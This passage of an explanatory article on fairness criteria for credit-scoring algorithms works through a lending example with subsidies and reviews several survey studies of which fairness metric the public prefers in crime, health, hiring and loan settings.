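Under Green's approach, the lender would first find out why fewer people in group B repay. If high interest rates are the cause, cheaper loans might raise the group's repayment rate to 50%. If the score remained as accurate, a single 50% cutoff would approve 1,500 people from each group, including half of the repayers in each. Parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds would all hold, so the lender would not have to decide which to relax.

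A reform can also unexpectedly widen the selection gap. Suppose the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, and the government agrees to cover two-thirds of every loss. The lender's most profitable cutoff would fall to a 25% chance of repayment for everyone. Approvals in group B would rise from 250 to 1,250, but the lender would also approve all 4,000 people in group A, because each has at least a 33% chance of repaying. The selection gap would grow from 31 points to 69.

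Green acknowledges that questions about social hierarchies are difficult and politically contested. Raghavan adds that a private company may lack both the expertise and the incentive to answer them. The theorems also apply to predictions about who needs help, although the resulting disparities may be easier to accept. Green's approach cannot fully replace the other positions, because the lender still has to choose a cutoff for current applicants.

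### What surveys say about public preferences

Some researchers have asked the public which criterion it prefers. The answers vary so much between studies that they do not settle the question.

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) reports the strongest result for parity. The study gave 100 online workers a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 a scenario about skin cancer. In each of up to 20 tests, participants saw the true outcomes for ten invented people and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. The researchers tested which of four criteria best explained each person's choices. Parity was the best fit for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, while equal false negative rates were the best fit for only 4% and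 0%.

These results have little bearing on lending. In the crime scenario, a false negative is a reoffender labeled low-risk, so equalizing false negative rates does not protect people who would not reoffend. Equalizing false positive rates would protect them, but the main test left out that option. The two algorithms were also always equally accurate, so participants never had to weigh parity against accuracy.

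Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, instead explained the criteria and asked people to choose one for hiring and for two kinds of award. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries, but only 1,533 of the 4,000 answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly.

| Country | Passed the comprehension check | Most popular criterion |
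|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds |
| France | 241 | Equal numbers selected from each group, whatever the groups' sizes |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity |

Only 30% to 40% of these participants chose the same criterion in all three scenarios. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that equal numbers may have been popular in France because it is the easiest criterion to understand, or because some people chose at random and it was the first option.

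The criterion people prefer also depends on the setting. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), participants gave the most weight to equal accuracy and the least to equal opportunity. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit ratings, participants chose equal opportunity 20 times, less often than counterfactual fairness (31 times) or a criterion of their own (28 times). Counterfactual fairness means that the decision would be the same if the applicant belonged to another group.

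Larger studies of loans suggest that many people care more about performance than about any of these criteria. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision makers for bail and bank loans. The gap in false positive rates between white and minority applicants affected their choices, but they did not give it high priority. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), 75% of participants preferred the more accurate options for mortgages, including 43% who accepted high bias as a result. Neither study shows whether people would choose parity or equal opportunity when the two conflict.

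Preferences can also change when people get help thinking about the choice. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked participants to choose a metric for an agency that offers job coaching to unemployed people. Some were first guided to consider how much each outcome would help or harm the job seekers, and who deserved a place. They chose different metrics from participants who had no guidance. The paper's reported rates are inconsistent, though, because its figures for white job seekers imply an accuracy of about 62%, but it gives 77%. A lender that surveyed its customers would still have to decide how to explain the options, and the explanation could affect which criterion they chose.
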